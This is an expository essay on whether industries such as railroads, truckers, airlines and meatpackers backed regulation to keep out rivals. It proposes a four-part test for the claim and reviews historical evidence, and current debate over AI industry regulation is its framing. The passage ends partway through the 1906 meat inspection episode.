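# Industries that first opposed regulation and later supported it, and whether they did so to keep out rivals

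## The claim, and what it takes to show it

Governments regulate industries to keep products safe and hold down prices, among other reasons. Firms usually resist because rules cost them money and limit what they can do, but some later ask for regulation. The best-known American examples are railroads, meatpackers, telephone and electricity companies, drug makers, the chemical company DuPont, the cigarette maker Philip Morris and, more recently, internet companies.

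One explanation is that large firms come to see regulation as protection, an idea that George Stigler and other economists turned into formal theory in the 1970s and 1980s. The claim is usually that a large firm fights regulation at first, then asks for it once it can bear the costs and its smaller rivals cannot. In a version from Hardcore Software, a newsletter on the technology business, the market leader believes that it has a huge lead and that new rules will raise the cost of entry for everyone behind it.

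Critics now say that AI companies want regulation to keep out rivals. The investor Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies want "a government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (the US competition and consumer-protection agency), said that in his personal opinion, companies seeking both new rules and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

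### The vocabulary

Suppose a town council proposes new rules for kitchens. The town's existing bakeries are *incumbents*, firms already established in a market when someone proposes a rule. If the council makes every new bakery install a $50,000 ventilation system but exempts existing ones, the rule is an *entry barrier*, a cost or legal requirement that new firms must meet and that protects firms already in the market. Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether a cost still counts as a barrier if incumbents had to pay it too. The broader definition, which includes such costs, is more useful here because critics often complain about rules that bind every firm alike.

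Such rules can still favour large firms, because some of the costs of obeying them do not rise with sales. A *fixed compliance cost*, such as a $10,000 yearly kitchen audit, is about the same however much a firm sells. A *variable compliance cost*, such as a levy of five cents on every loaf, grows with each unit sold. The audit costs five cents a loaf for a bakery that sells 200,000 loaves a year, and a dollar a loaf for one that sells 10,000. The levy costs both bakeries five cents a loaf. If bread sells at $4 a loaf, the audit costs the small bakery 25% of its revenue and the large one 1.25%.

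The think tank R Street makes the same calculation for larger firms in *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent*. A $2 million compliance burden is 0.2% of revenue for a billion-dollar company and 20% for a startup with $10 million. This comparison holds only if the startup has to obey the rule and pays as much as the larger company to do so. Legislators often exempt small firms, and a small firm with one product may have less to document. The calculation is therefore a reason to check whether a particular rule keeps rivals out, which depends on the rule's details.

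*Pre-emption* occurs when a national law overrides state or local laws on the same matter. A baker who sells packaged bread in ten states may need ten different labels. A national labelling law with a pre-emption clause would let her use one label in all of them.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when officials make or apply regulation in the interest of the regulated firms rather than the public, as when bakers who sit on a town's licensing board turn down every application for a new bakery. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom 2013) calls the idea "much-abused" and asks for a more rigorous definition. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss offer a stricter one, quoted in Wallach's review of their book, under which regulation must move away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Applying this definition requires deciding what the public interest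 is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed, and he treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong.

Capture and the exclusion of rivals overlap less than critics tend to assume, so showing one does not show the other. A rule that keeps out rivals can still serve the public if those rivals sell dangerous goods. An industry can also capture its regulator to get lax inspection, which makes entry easier for everyone.

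### A test in four parts

The claim combines several statements that need different kinds of evidence. Separated, they make a four-part test:

1. Early opposition: the firm opposed regulation when it first became a serious prospect.
2. Later support: the same firm afterwards supported regulation of the same activity.
3. Exclusion as a purpose: keeping out rivals was one of the firm's reasons, as its internal documents or the clauses it asked for show.
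4. Exclusion as an effect: because of the rule, rivals left the market or never entered it.

Early opposition is often hard to establish, because the firm that opposed regulation has to be the same one that later supported it. Hardcore Software says that the new large technology companies have battled regulation "directly or historically" for about a century, but "historically" here attributes the conduct of older companies to younger ones. There may also have been no firms to oppose regulation early on. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes how firms enter the market as a technology emerges and grow into a political interest group as an industry develops around it. If a firm took no position when it was small, its later support is not a change of mind.

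The rule a company first opposed and the one it later supported must also be comparable. A company that fights a strict bill and then backs a mild one may have held the same view throughout.

The best evidence of a firm's purpose is what its people wrote to each other when they didn't expect outsiders to read it. Such papers usually come out through lawsuits, official investigations or archives, often decades later, so old cases tend to be better documented than recent ones. The next best evidence is the wording the firm asked for in the rule. A request to remove an exemption for small firms points towards an intent to keep out rivals. So does a request for a licence that existing firms receive automatically, or for a technical standard that only one company's equipment meets. Evidence that a firm gained from a rule is much weaker, because firms also gain from rules they neither wanted nor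 expected to benefit from. Public statements are weak evidence in either direction, since a firm would talk about safety whether or not it meant it.

Showing that a rule had the effect of excluding rivals requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to restrain the largest banks, shows why this is difficult. R Street blames compliance costs for a 30% fall in the number of community banks, which it defines as those with less than $10 billion in assets, from 6,802 in 2012 to 4,750 in 2019. But small American banks had been merging and closing for decades before 2010, and the raw count doesn't show how much of the decline was due to the law. Firms that never opened are even harder to count. The usual remedy is to compare the number of new firms before and after the rule, preferably alongside a similar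 market that the rule did not cover.

Each part of the test can be true while the others are false. Many firms oppose a rule until they lose. A firm may also support regulation from the day it opens. Regulation can exclude rivals even when nobody intended it to. If R Street is right about the banks, a law aimed at the largest banks reduced the number of small ones, and it would have done so even if no large bank had ever asked for it.

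A firm can also want to keep out rivals and fail, because it has to guess where competition will come from. The newsletter Hardcore Software gives the example of the American telephone company AT&T, which settled an antitrust case in 1982 by giving up its local telephone companies and keeping long-distance service. It describes the settlement as a form of capture, in which AT&T kept the business it expected to matter. The growth then came in mobile telephones, which AT&T had given little thought.

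### Other reasons to change sides

Even if a firm clearly opposed regulation at first and supported it later, its motive for supporting it may not have been to keep out rivals. Six other motives are worth checking, and several can apply at once.

Apart from keeping out rivals, the most common motive for supporting regulation is probably to head off a harsher rule. A writer in City Journal notes that companies regulate themselves voluntarily in part to "stave off" government intervention, and they may ask for a mild law for the same reason. R Street similarly notes that established firms have strong reasons to shape regulation that looks inevitable. Timing is the main clue to this motive. Support should appear when a stricter bill gains votes or a court rules against the industry, and fade when the danger passes. The firm should also want the requirements to be light for everybody. A firm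 trying to exclude rivals would want the rule even with no threat in sight, and would accept heavy requirements as long as the burden fell mainly on others.

A firm may support national regulation because it wants one rule in place of many state ones. Evidence for this motive is that the firm backs the national bill while it contains a clause pre-empting state laws, and withdraws its support when legislators remove the clause. A large firm that mainly wanted to exclude small national competitors might prefer to keep the state laws, because learning fifty rulebooks is a fixed cost that weighs more heavily on small firms. If the competitors are local, it might instead prefer a demanding national standard, which could badly hurt a firm that sells in a single state and has only one rulebook to learn.

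Sometimes a firm supports regulation to win back buyers. After a scandal, customers who cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one may stop buying from everyone, and a government inspector's stamp can bring them back. If so, one would expect sales to have dropped before the firm changed sides, and the firm to ask for something buyers can see, such as a label or a seal. This motive is easy to mistake for exclusion because the firm will insist that the rule bind its rivals too, since one careless seller can frighten customers away from the whole trade. The firm's attitude to small rivals that meet the standard distinguishes the two motives. A firm worried about trust does not object to them, and may even support public funding for inspections.

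A company may also support regulation to protect itself from lawsuits. A statute may bar certain claims, or let a company defend itself in court by showing that it obeyed the regulator. The law professor Zephyr Teachout's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) argues that immunity from existing law could be worth trillions of dollars to AI companies and their investors. This motive differs from keeping out rivals, because even a company with no competitors would value the protection. Some evidence fits both motives. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) says that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits and a startup cannot, while liability "scales with what a product does". He takes one company's preference for audits, and its silence on liability, as a sign of regulatory capture, but a company that only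 feared being sued would have the same preference. To tell the motives apart, one would have to know whether the company wanted small firms to have the protection from lawsuits, and whether it wanted them to face the audits.

Firms that have agreed to keep prices up have a different problem: each can gain by secretly undercutting the rest, so private agreements tend to collapse. A regulator that sets minimum prices, or makes every firm publish its rates and stick to them, can punish firms that cheat. The signs of this motive are a history of failed private agreements and a request for control of prices or output. The aim is to restrain rivals already in the market, whereas exclusion aims to push rivals out or keep them from entering. The two motives often go together, because high prices attract newcomers and the agreement will not last unless something stops them. Andreessen's phrase about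 a protected cartel covers both motives.

Finally, new evidence may have persuaded the firm that its product does harm. If so, its change of position should follow a scientific finding more closely than a commercial event. Internal memos should show the firm's own scientists taking the finding seriously, and the firm may start to act before any law obliges it to, at some cost to itself. Critics are right to suspect this explanation, since every firm would like people to believe it. But R Street, which is generally skeptical of heavy regulation, says that established firms can "genuinely advocate for safety" while protecting their market position. Part of the test is therefore whether excluding rivals was one of the firm's purposes, and a firm can meet that part even if it is sincere about safety.

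### Which cases people remember

People who make the claim usually argue from precedent, as Carney (2026) does in the title of *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*. The well-known precedents are a selective sample. A company that denounces a law and then embraces it makes a good story, so authors repeat it, but hardly anyone counts the industries that opposed a rule, lost, complied and kept complaining.

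Collecting only the cases that fit the claim can mislead, as an invented example shows. Imagine 100 industries that faced new regulation. The leading firms changed sides in 20 of them, and small firms lost ground in 10 of those 20. In the other 80, the leading firms never changed sides, and small firms lost ground in 40. Small firms therefore lost ground in half the industries of each kind, so whether the leading firms changed sides was unrelated to how small firms fared. An author who collected only the ten industries where both things happened could describe each one accurately and still suggest a link that does not exist.

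Scholars of capture have long known that their evidence is thin. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call this "an open secret in the field" and cite the legal scholar Richard Posner's 1974 complaint that empirical work on capture had not been systematic. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss add that several generations of research have mostly found correlations between what regulators or legislatures decided and what an interested group wanted. Such a correlation would also appear if the group had merely wanted something reasonable.

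The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a study by the economist Singla, who found that large firms generally oppose regulation but push for the particular rules that hurt small firms. If that is right, steady opposition is normal, and a collection of only the rules that large firms supported would leave out most of their conduct. The second part of the finding helps the critics because it suggests that some large firms favor rules for their effect on competitors without any public change of position that a historian could notice.

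The way cases are selected can hide exclusion as well as exaggerate it. When a firm shapes a rule quietly, there is no reversal to write about, and a rival that never opened leaves no records. Individual histories can show whether exclusion has ever worked this way, and how. Measuring how often it happens requires data on many firms and many rules, including the rules that large companies fought to the end.

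## Railroads, trucks and airlines, 1870 to 1980

In the 1870s many farmers in the American Midwest had only one railroad within reach. It could charge them more to carry grain fifty miles than it charged for several hundred miles between cities where it had competitors. Farmers in the Grange, a rural association, joined local merchants in asking state legislatures to limit railroad rates, and by 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin had passed "Granger" laws.

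The railroads fought the state rate laws. In Wisconsin the heads of the two largest companies told the governor that they would disregard the new rates, and railroads in several states went to court. They lost in 1877, when the Supreme Court upheld the states' power to set rates. Justice Stephen Field dissented. According to lecture notes on Voteview, he argued that rate regulation in effect confiscated private property. Poole and Rosenthal (1994), in *Congress and Railroad Regulation*, note that railroad capital also tended to leave states that regulated harshly for friendlier ones, which limited what any one legislature could do. Wisconsin repealed its rate limits in 1876. In 1886, in the Wabash case, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rate law and held that only Congress could regulate traffic between states.

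### From pools to a federal commission

Railroads struggled with competition from one another as well as with hostile legislatures. Carlton and Picker (2014), in *Antitrust and Regulation*, explain that a railroad had high fixed costs and could not move its track if a route had too little traffic for two lines. Each line then had reason to accept almost any price that covered the cost of running the train. To prevent price wars, railroads openly formed pools, which divided freight and profits among the members. But members cheated by secretly giving large customers rebates on the published rate, and the others could not ask a court to enforce the agreement.

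By the mid-1880s some railroad men thought a federal commission might suit them. In 1884 Charles Francis Adams Jr., a director of the Union Pacific and soon its president, wrote to Congressman John D. Long that the wording of the bill hardly mattered. Technology Liberation Front's *big business vs regulation* (2008) reprints the passage, which includes the line "Everything depends upon the men who, so to speak, are inside of it." Adams is a poor example of a businessman who changed sides, even though the passage reads like a plan for regulatory capture. He had spent the 1870s as a railroad commissioner in Massachusetts, so he believed in commissions before he ran a railroad.

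William Vanderbilt, head of the New York Central, and its lawyer Chauncey Depew are better examples. The libertarian Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* calls them early converts, and Depew later wrote that commissions were necessary "for the protection of both the public and the railroads". Other executives expected disaster. In his 1937 *Letter on the Fiftieth Anniversary of the Interstate Commerce Commission*, President Franklin Roosevelt recalled that the president of one large Eastern railroad had said the law creating the commission would halve the value of Western farmland, and that another magnate had predicted a panic.

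The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 made railroads the first industry under federal regulation. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* attributes the law largely to decades of public demand. The act created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), required "reasonable and just" rates, and made railroads publish them. It also forbade a railroad to charge more for a short haul than for a longer one over the same route, and banned pools, which railroads had been using to keep prices up.

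Five years later at least one railroad president, Charles Perkins of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy, wanted to be rid of the ICC. He raised the idea with Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became US Attorney General in 1893. Olney advised against it. He wrote that the courts had by then limited the commission so much that it satisfied "the public clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal" (as quoted on The Quotations Page). He added that commissioners would lean further towards the railroads as the agency aged, and that the wise course was to use it.

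Critics of regulation often quote this letter. Because it was private advice, it is good evidence of a wish for weak supervision that would keep voters from demanding something stronger, but Olney's argument does not depend on keeping anyone out of the railroad business. The letter also shows that Perkins still opposed the commission in 1892.

In 1897 the Supreme Court weakened the ICC again, ruling that it could reject a rate but could not set one. The same year, by five votes to four, the Court held that railroads broke the antitrust law when they agreed on rates among themselves. The railroads continued to do so, and the ICC came to sympathise with them. It reported for 1901 that the antitrust rulings had "produced no practical effect upon the railway operations of the country", and that it was difficult to see how railroads could operate without acting together.

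The Elkins Act of 1903 gave the railroads a way to stop the secret rebates that had broken up their pools. Suppose two lines each publish a rate of $1 a barrel for oil, and one secretly refunds 20 cents to a large refiner. Under the 1887 law, the commission could act only when an injured party complained, and the other line's simplest response was to refund 25 cents. After 1903, the commission could go to court on its own initiative against a railroad that charged less than its published rate, and both the railroad and the refiner risked heavy fines.

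Rebates went to big customers, so they had also hurt small businesses. Poole and Rosenthal trace the bills that led to the 1887 Act to independent oil refiners in Pennsylvania, who were under pressure from John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. A ban on secret discounts therefore suited both railroads that wanted firm prices and small shippers that wanted the same price as Rockefeller.

None of these laws stopped anyone from building a railroad. New companies laid track alongside existing lines in the 1880s, and Vanderbilt bought one of them, so incumbents had reason to want protection from entry. A few states began to restrict new lines, but Congress did not do so until the Transportation Act of 1920. That law gave the ICC full control over rates, required it to allow railroads a fair return on their property, and made new track subject to an *entry certificate*, a permit that a firm gets by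 showing a regulator that the public needs its service. *Anti-Competition Regulation* (Fleming 2020) cites a legal study which found that Congress debated other parts of the bill but ignored the certificate clause. The national network had stopped growing by then, so there were few new railroads to keep out.

### Kolko and his critics

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads were the most important advocates of federal regulation between 1877 and 1916. He thought they wanted it because their pools kept collapsing and state governments were hostile to them. His strongest example is the Elkins Act, which lawyers for the Pennsylvania Railroad helped draft.

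Edward Purcell disputed the first part of this account in a 1967 article on businessmen and the 1887 Act. He found that the law was backed by many different groups that felt threatened by the new national economy and wanted federal protection from it. Railroad managers were one of these groups, and they were divided among themselves.

Albro Martin disputed the later part. In *Enterprise Denied* (1971) he argued that once the Hepburn Act of 1906 had given the ICC power over maximum rates, the commissioners sided with the railroads' customers and refused increases that rising costs made necessary, which left the railroads short of investment. The history of the Commerce Court supports him. Congress created the court in 1910 to hear appeals from the ICC, and according to Carlton and Picker, it often overturned the commission's decisions to the detriment of shippers. The public came to detest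 it, and Congress abolished it in 1913. If the railroads had controlled federal policy, they probably would not have lost a court that ruled in their favour.

Poole and Rosenthal (1993) later tested the argument against roll-call votes in Congress in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*. They placed each congressman on a left-right scale based on his votes on every kind of issue. They then compared how well his position on that scale and local economic interests, such as the amount of railroad capital and the value of farmland, predicted his votes on railroads. The left-right position predicted the votes better, and the local measures added little.

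The most telling vote came on 30 July 1886, when the House chose between a bill by John Reagan of Texas, which was relatively hard on the railroads, and a milder Senate bill. Reagan's won by 134 to 104. Members from the former Confederacy, then the anti-corporate wing of Congress, supported it by 57 to 4, while the other members opposed it by 100 to 77. The railroads' opponents therefore supplied the core of the majority. Still, the final Act kept the Senate's idea of a commission, which the railroads preferred to enforcement by the courts, and it passed by 219 to 41 in the House and 43 to 15 in the Senate. A lobby may also have shaped a single clause, which votes on whole bills would not reveal.

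Share prices give a different kind of evidence, because investors will pay more for shares if they expect a law to raise profits. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, studied how railroad shares responded to the law and concluded that it helped both the railroads and the customers who shipped over short distances. Both could gain because the law barred railroads from charging more for a short haul than for a longer one on the same route. For example, a railroad might charge 50 cents a sack from Chicago to New York, where it has competitors, and 70 cents from a town halfway along, where it has none. Under the rule, it must lower the town's price, raise the Chicago price, or do some of each. After that, if it cuts the Chicago price below the town's price, it must cut the town's price to match, so each railroad has less reason to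 start a price war. Customers who ship over long distances lose. The commission's early interpretations of the rule later reduced shareholders' gains.

On this evidence, the railroads meet the first part of the four-part test, early opposition, but only partly meet the second, later support. They had fought laws that cut their prices, whereas the federal regulation some of them later favoured was a weak commission and a ban on discounts. There is little sign that they wanted federal regulation in order to exclude new railroads. Kolko's own evidence suggests that they wanted to stop existing lines from undercutting one another. Federal law also could not have kept out a new railroad before 1920.

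### Trucks and the right to object

The railroads then faced competition from trucks, which they could not limit by agreement among themselves. Langlois (2021), in *An Elephants’ Graveyard*, explains that the ICC had kept rates low for politically powerful shippers of bulk goods and high for manufactured products. Truckers took the manufactured products, which were lighter and worth more, and left the railroads with the rest.

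The railroads asked Congress to regulate their new competitors, the truckers. The ICC and many state regulators also wanted this, while farm groups and many shippers opposed it because they benefited from cheap trucking. The truckers' national association at first preferred to police its own industry under one of the Roosevelt administration's codes of fair competition. After the Supreme Court struck down those codes in May 1935, the association began to support regulation by the ICC. Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act that August, with an exemption for farm produce.

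Under the Act, a trucking company needed an entry certificate to carry most goods between states. Companies already operating in June 1935 could claim certificates for their existing routes without proving that the public needed the service. This exemption is a sign that the Act was meant to keep out new competitors.

In 1960, a man who wanted to carry furniture from Atlanta to Chicago first had to apply to the ICC for a certificate, naming the goods and the route. The ICC gave public notice, and any company already serving the route, including a railroad, could file a protest. At the hearing, he had to show that he was fit to run the service and that "public convenience and necessity" required it, which usually meant finding furniture makers who would testify that the existing service was inadequate. His future competitors could cross-examine those witnesses and argue that their own trucks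 had room, or that a newcomer would take traffic they needed to stay in business. The ICC could then refuse the certificate, grant it, or grant it for fewer goods and places than he had requested, and the losing side could appeal to the courts. Offering lower prices did not by itself entitle him to a certificate.

Under state regulation, the right to object had already helped existing carriers keep out rivals. Fleming cites a 1926 case in which the Illinois supreme court set aside a certificate that the state commission had granted to a new bus line. The court ruled that the two railroads already serving the route must have "the first right to furnish" the bus service themselves.

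A company could enter the market more quickly by buying a certificate from a company that already had one. Truckers carrying farm produce needed no certificate, and neither did manufacturers carrying their own goods in their own trucks. According to Langlois, regulation therefore mattered most for companies that combined many small shipments in one truck, which required a network of routes.

The railroads' support for regulating trucks in 1935 is the clearest case in this history of an industry trying to use regulation to keep out rivals, and it largely failed. Trucks kept taking the railroads' traffic, especially after interstate highway construction began in the 1950s. Established trucking companies got most of the benefit. In 1948 Congress allowed them to set rates jointly without fear of antitrust prosecution, and by the 1970s they and the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, were the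 main defenders of a system the railroads had asked for. The truckers' association had accepted regulation late and for its own reasons, and then found that it kept out competitors.

Meanwhile, the same commission could stop the railroads from competing. In 1961 the Southern Railroad designed a grain car four times the usual size, which would have lowered costs by 60%. The ICC refused to approve the car, saying it would hurt competitors, and the company spent four years in litigation before it could run the cars.

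### Airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board

The airlines never seriously opposed regulation, so they fail the first part of the test. By the mid-1930s they were bidding for government airmail contracts at prices that lost them money, and their trade association lobbied for the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. The Act created the agency that soon became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which controlled fares and decided who could fly between states. The law restricted entry more severely than anything the railroads had obtained in 1887.

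Sixteen companies that already flew the main interstate routes received certificates automatically and became known as the trunk carriers. The CAB admitted no new trunk carriers over the next forty years. A Senate inquiry under Edward Kennedy counted 79 applications from outsiders between 1950 and 1974, and the board had granted none. The board did license smaller airlines to serve minor towns, and it sometimes let one trunk carrier onto another's route, so travellers had some choice. But mergers had reduced the sixteen trunk carriers to about ten by the 1970s.

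The CAB had no power over flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares on those flights with the fares it regulated. Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest in Texas needed no federal certificate for in-state flights, and they charged roughly half of what the trunk carriers charged for interstate trips of similar length. Good weather and busy routes explain part of the gap, since both lower an airline's costs. Many economists were still persuaded by the size of the gap that the board was keeping fares up.

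Joskow, Noll and colleagues (1994), in *Economic Regulation*, see hardly any efficiency argument for controlling prices in trucking or airlines. The usual argument for such control is that one firm can serve a market more cheaply than several, as a single water company can. Trucks and aeroplanes can move to another route if business is bad, so a second company wastes little by trying a route. Conditions in these industries in the 1930s may have made price wars look dangerous, but they do not explain why the rules lasted four decades.

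### What happened when the barriers fell

Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 passed despite intense lobbying against it by trucking companies and the Teamsters. The act made certificates much easier to get, and competitors could no longer block an applicant just by showing that they would lose business. If certificates had been keeping firms out, new firms should have entered and prices should have fallen.

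The number of trucking companies with interstate authority rose from 17,000 in 1980 to more than 40,000 in 1990, according to Langlois. Many of the added companies were already in business, hauling farm produce, working within one state, or driving as subcontractors for companies that held certificates. The increase therefore overstates the number of start-ups, but it is still evidence of exclusion, because the law had kept these working truckers out of the larger market. The ICC also gave some 5,000 companies authority to operate nationwide, which it had never done before 1980.

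The price of a certificate is better evidence. A certificate gave only permission to operate, so a buyer was paying for protection from competitors who didn't have one. In the mid-1970s a certificate cost roughly half a million dollars, in 1982 money. After deregulation the price fell to nothing, because almost any applicant could get a certificate from the government. Some of the fall came before Congress acted, because commissioners appointed by Presidents Ford and Carter were already granting certificates more freely.

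It is less clear who received the gains from protection. Crandall (1986), in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, puts the value of all trucking certificates at 15 to 20% of the industry's annual revenue. If buyers expected a 10% return on what they paid, the certificates added only about 2% of revenue to owners' annual profits. Langlois reports that the total gain from protection was about 15% of revenue a year. Fear of deregulation may have lowered certificate prices, but most of the difference more likely went to drivers. In 1980 trucking workers earned $9.18 an hour, against $6.66 for all private-sector workers. Over the next four years trucking pay rose by 13.9%, while the private-sector average rose by 25.1%.

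This may help explain why the Teamsters lobbied alongside their employers. It also complicates the idea that incumbents use regulation to enrich their shareholders. A company that bought its certificate at the market price had paid for the protection in advance, so it earned only an ordinary profit until the certificate became worthless.

Airline owners gained even less. Crandall finds that the airlines were not earning large monopoly profits before 1978, although the Civil Aeronautics Board had kept out every new trunk carrier for forty years. Because fares were fixed, the airlines competed by flying more often with emptier planes, and they also agreed to generous wages and work rules. An entry barrier can therefore exclude rivals and raise prices without making the protected firms rich.

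Fares fell, and the economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that by the early 1990s they were about 22% lower than they would have been under continued regulation. The number of airlines is harder to interpret. New companies such as People Express entered quickly, but many of them failed or sold out to larger airlines within a decade, so someone who counted airlines in 1990 could easily have mistakenly concluded that the CAB had never kept anyone out. Carlton and Picker find the same pattern across the transport and communications industries they examine, with prices falling while mergers left fewer and larger firms.

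Deregulating trucks and railroads also saved shippers and consumers at least $20 billion a year in 1988 dollars, by one estimate that Langlois quotes. The estimate does not separate the effect of letting in new truckers from that of freeing existing companies to change their prices and routes. For example, ICC rules had often made trucks return empty from long trips, and ending that practice would have saved fuel even if no new company had entered.

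The railroads won back much of their freedom to set prices in the Staggers Rail Act of 1980. By then the largest of them, the Penn Central, had gone bankrupt, and its government-owned successor, Conrail, had at first lost more than $30 million a quarter. Conrail made a profit in 1981, during a recession, and rail rates generally fell. Between 1980 and 1998, the freight American railroads moved per employee rose from 2 million to 7.5 million ton-miles a year.

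## Meatpackers and federal inspection, 1880 to 1910

Until about 1880, railroads carried live cattle from the West to eastern cities, where butchers slaughtered them for local sale. About 40% of a fat steer's weight is not meat, so buyers paid to ship bones and offal. The animals also lost weight on the journey. In the 1880s three Chicago firms, Armour, Swift and Morris, began shipping carcasses east in refrigerated rail cars instead.

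The large packers also made money from parts that a small butcher threw away. *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection* (Farrington 1908) gives figures for 34 cattle slaughtered in about 1905. Apart from the meat and the hide, each animal yielded by-products worth $11.05, or about 14% of the price of the live animal. A large packer could therefore undersell a local butcher who had paid the same price for his cattle.

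The economist Patrick Newman reports in *Playing the Defense* (2024) that retail meat prices fell by 6 to 8% a year between 1883 and 1889. The Chicago firms, which critics called the Beef Trust, made agreements to control prices, but these kept collapsing, as the railroads' pools had. The number of slaughtering and meatpacking plants nationwide rose from 872 in 1879 to 1,367 in 1889.

American packers lost customers abroad when Germany and other European countries banned their pork between 1879 and 1881. These countries cited trichinosis, a disease caused by worms in undercooked pork, though European farmers and packers also wanted protection from cheap imports. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882.

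### The law of 1891

Much of the early pressure for inspection came from the big packers' rivals. In 1889 local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures for laws banning the sale of fresh meat unless an inspector had seen the animal alive, a condition that carcasses from Chicago could not meet. Armour challenged the rule in court, and in 1890 the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's version. The rule would have been an entry barrier protecting small firms, since the Chicago packers were newcomers to eastern cities where local slaughterhouses were already established.

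Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, finds that the same two groups were behind the Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal antitrust law, and the federal Meat Inspection Act of 1891: local slaughterhouses that were losing customers to refrigerated beef, and farmers who sold their cattle to the big packers. According to the economist Marc Law (2024), in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, the slaughterhouses expected inspectors to confirm that Chicago beef was unwholesome, while the farmers expected them to show that western cattle were healthy. Both groups wanted antitrust law to restrain the big packers, who were stronger competitors to the slaughterhouses and, the farmers believed, were holding down the price of cattle.

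In the antitrust debate, Congressman Richard Bland of Missouri said that no trust was robbing western farmers of more money than the "so-called Big Four beef trust" (quoted in Lauck 1998, *Competition in the Grain Belt Meatpacking Sector after World War II*). Libecap doubts such complaints and thinks a change in technology hurt the farmers and small packers. If he is right, Congress passed the Sherman Act at least partly to protect struggling producers, rather than to lower prices for consumers.

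Historians disagree about how serious a problem disease was. Libecap, quoted in Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*, found "no evidence of a major health issue at that time over beef consumption". Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"*, reply that by 1900 tuberculosis in cattle was a serious and growing threat to people as well as animals, and that regulation arose from genuine concern about health. In a later book, which Law summarises, they add that the major packers frequently sold diseased meat because customers couldn't tell. They also estimate that eliminating Texas fever, a cattle disease spread by ticks, brought benefits worth 9 to 20 times its cost. People do not catch Texas fever, though, so that estimate shows the value of protecting herds, not of inspecting meat. The two sides are also partly discussing different things, since Libecap's remark is about beef around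 1890, whereas the European bans were on pork. Even Newman, who is hostile to the inspection laws, accepts that Chicago pork sometimes carried trichinosis.

The big packers had mixed views at first. In 1884 Nelson Morris and the Chicago Live Stock Exchange lobbied against the creation of the Bureau of Animal Industry, a federal agency for controlling livestock disease. The packers also hesitated to ask for inspection of their exports, because asking might look like an admission that the meat was unsafe. But the bans on their exports were costing them sales, and that same year their lobbyist proposed a voluntary inspection scheme that the packers would fund. By 1889 they wanted taxpayers to pay for inspection.

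In 1890 the Senate considered a bill that would have required inspection at the port of export. An Armour lobbyist got Congress to allow inspection in Chicago instead, and to require it for salted meat only where the importing country did. Germany found the resulting law too weak. The 1891 Act required inspection before and after slaughter for exported meat, and offered inspection to packers who sold across state lines. Philip Armour told the *Chicago Tribune* that there was "no objection to it on our part".

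The Bureau of Animal Industry reported in 1894 that it was inspecting meat at 46 slaughterhouses in 17 cities. Exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900, although Germany kept its restrictions. Newman argues that the free inspection stamp helped large packers at the expense of small ones, and notes that the number of plants fell to 1,080 by 1899. Inspection is a doubtful explanation for the decline, because small packers could still sell uninspected meat anywhere in the United States, and cheap refrigerated beef would have closed many local slaughterhouses without any law. Large packers also lost money when an inspector condemned an animal. Some secretly sold the condemned meat in the United States until Congress introduced penalties in 1895.

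### From *The Jungle* to the law of 1906

In February 1906 the socialist writer Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about workers in the Chicago packing houses. He wanted readers to sympathise with the workers, but they were more disturbed by what he wrote about the meat, and meat sales fell. J. Ogden Armour, who now ran his father's company, responded in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the large packers strongly favoured government inspection and that evading it would be commercially "suicidal".

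In their findings for President Theodore Roosevelt, Department of Agriculture staff accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation, though they were also defending their own department's inspectors. Roosevelt then sent two outsiders, the labor commissioner Charles Neill and the reformer James Reynolds, who spent two and a half weeks in Chicago. Reynolds and Neill (1906), in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, stated as fact only what they had checked in person. They found that workers handled fresh carcasses fairly cleanly as far as the cooling room, but shovelled meat for sausages and cans off dirty wooden floors. One heap of scraps intended for "potted ham" contained pigskin and bits of rope.

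The two men found labels on cans stating that an inspector had examined the contents under the 1891 Act, when inspectors had examined only the animal at slaughter. Newman and other critics of the report say that the men knew nothing about packing and were shocked by the ordinary sights of a slaughterhouse. That may be true of some passages, but it does not explain the finding about the labels.

Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana had meanwhile drafted an amendment to the annual agriculture bill, and the Senate passed it on 25 May without opposition. It extended inspection to every stage of production, let the Secretary of Agriculture set sanitary rules for the plants, and required dates on canned meat. The packers would pay for the inspectors through a fee on each animal. Roosevelt threatened to publish the Neill-Reynolds report if the House weakened the amendment, and he published it on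 4 June.

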